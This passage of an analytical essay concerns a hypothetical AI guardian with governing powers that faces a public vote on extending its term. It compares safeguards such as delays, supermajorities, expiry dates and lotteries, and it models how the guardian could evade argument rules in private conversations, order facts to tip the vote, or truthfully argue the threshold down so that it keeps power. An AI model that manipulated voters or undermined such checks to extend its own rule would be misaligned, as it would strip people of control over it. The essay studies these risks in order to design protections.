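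A guardian that followed the truth-only rule would also lose an ability people might want it to have. Suppose voters seemed likely to hand everything to a single powerful state, the worst option by every measure. The guardian could list the facts against that option, but it could not look for the argument most likely to change their minds.

### Delay, supermajorities and expiry dates

The remaining additions do not depend on controlling what the guardian says. A delay between the end of its campaign and the vote would let some of the persuasion wear off. In the experiments that followed people for months, most of the effect had disappeared by the end. The delay only helps if everyone stops campaigning, or if opponents can continue after the guardian stops. It does little against values that the guardian has cultivated for decades, and a long delay would be dangerous if the facts changed in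 the meantime.

If an extension requires a supermajority of 60 per cent, the guardian has to persuade more voters to get it approved, but fewer to get it rejected. The drafters therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about wrongly approving an extension or wrongly rejecting one.

An expiry date ends the guardian's powers unless people vote to renew them. Suppose the guardian has a 60 per cent chance of winning each vote and the votes are independent. Its chance of winning five in a row is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If people grow used to the guardian and its chance of winning each vote rises to 90 per cent, its chance of winning five in a row rises to about 59 per cent. Expiry dates therefore work best early, before people come to depend on the guardian. They also force a decision on schedule, even in the middle of a crisis.

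In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that AI agents should prefer reversible approaches and minimise irreversible side effects. Both sides of the handover vote can appeal to reversibility, even though it seems like an obvious tie-breaker when nobody is sure which outcome is best. Governments that take their powers back can return them to the guardian later, whereas twenty more years of dependence may leave them unable to take over at all. But nobody can reverse a global catastrophe, and the handover makes one more likely. The partial handback may be the easiest option to reverse, because people would regain practice at governing while the guardian kept monitoring pathogens and rival AIs.

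| Addition | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence on values | Direct arguments about what matters | Choice and timing of facts | People lose help with hard choices |
| Best case for every serious position | One-sided speeches | Order, quality and what counts as serious | Audits of private conversations |
| Disclosure of openness and preference | Posing as an impartial expert | Deference to the stated preference | Someone has to classify questions |
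| Limits on conversations | Reaching most voters | Influence on those it does reach | Less explanation, and a need for emergency exceptions |
| Independent advisers | Hidden facts and unanswered arguments | Unequal skill and shared leanings | Possibly another dangerous AI |
| Ban on choosing arguments for their effect | Deliberate steering, if the guardian obeys | Habitual leanings and secret violations | The guardian cannot tailor a warning |
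| Delay | Short-lived persuasion | Values shaped over decades | Slow response to new facts |
| Supermajority | Narrow wins for the guardian's continued rule | Steering towards the default | A majority may not get what it wants |
| Expiry date | Staying on without a vote | Growing dependence | Forced decisions during a crisis |
| Preference for reversible options | Choices that people can never undo | Disputes about which option is reversible | May rule out the best option |

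### Two additions in the handover vote

Suppose the drafters choose one addition of each kind. The guardian must present the best case for every serious position, and an extension needs 60 per cent of the vote. For simplicity, suppose only the extension and handing back on time are still on the ballot.

The guardian sends every voter the same message:

> The forecast risk of a global catastrophe over the next twenty years is 1 per cent if I stay and 3 per cent if I hand back all my powers. The lower risk favours extending my term if you care most about safety, but the decline of your institutions favours ending it on time if you care most about governing yourselves.

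Supporters of each option approve the wording of their own case, so the guardian cannot quietly weaken it. Suppose the extension gets 52 per cent when the safety sentence comes before the one about self-government and 48 per cent when it comes after. If a simple majority were enough, a guardian that chose the order could choose the winner. When a lottery decides the order for each voter, support averages 50 per cent whatever the guardian wants. The lottery does not show which side deserves to win, and a vote that close might be decided by something irrelevant, such as the weather on polling day.

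The 60 per cent threshold protects voters if the first rule fails. Suppose the guardian evades it in private conversations, and support for the extension starts at 45 per cent. If the guardian talks to everyone, wins over 21 per cent of those who disagree and faces no opposition, support rises to about 56.6 per cent. The extension would win clearly under simple majority rule, but it falls short of 60 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the threshold blocks the extension as long as support starts below about 49 per cent.

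A guardian that wanted to leave would have an easier task. If 62 per cent of voters supported the extension, it would need to lower support by just over 2 points. If supporters of the extension are equally easy to persuade, it could do this by talking to about 15 per cent of the electorate, chosen at random. The drafters might accept this because they fear permanent rule by the guardian more than an early handover, but a voter who puts safety first could reasonably object.

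They would also have to fix the threshold before the campaign and stop the guardian from arguing about it. Otherwise the guardian could truthfully argue that a 60 per cent rule lets a minority overrule most voters. If this persuaded people to lower the threshold to 55 per cent, the 56.6 per cent the guardian could already win would be enough.
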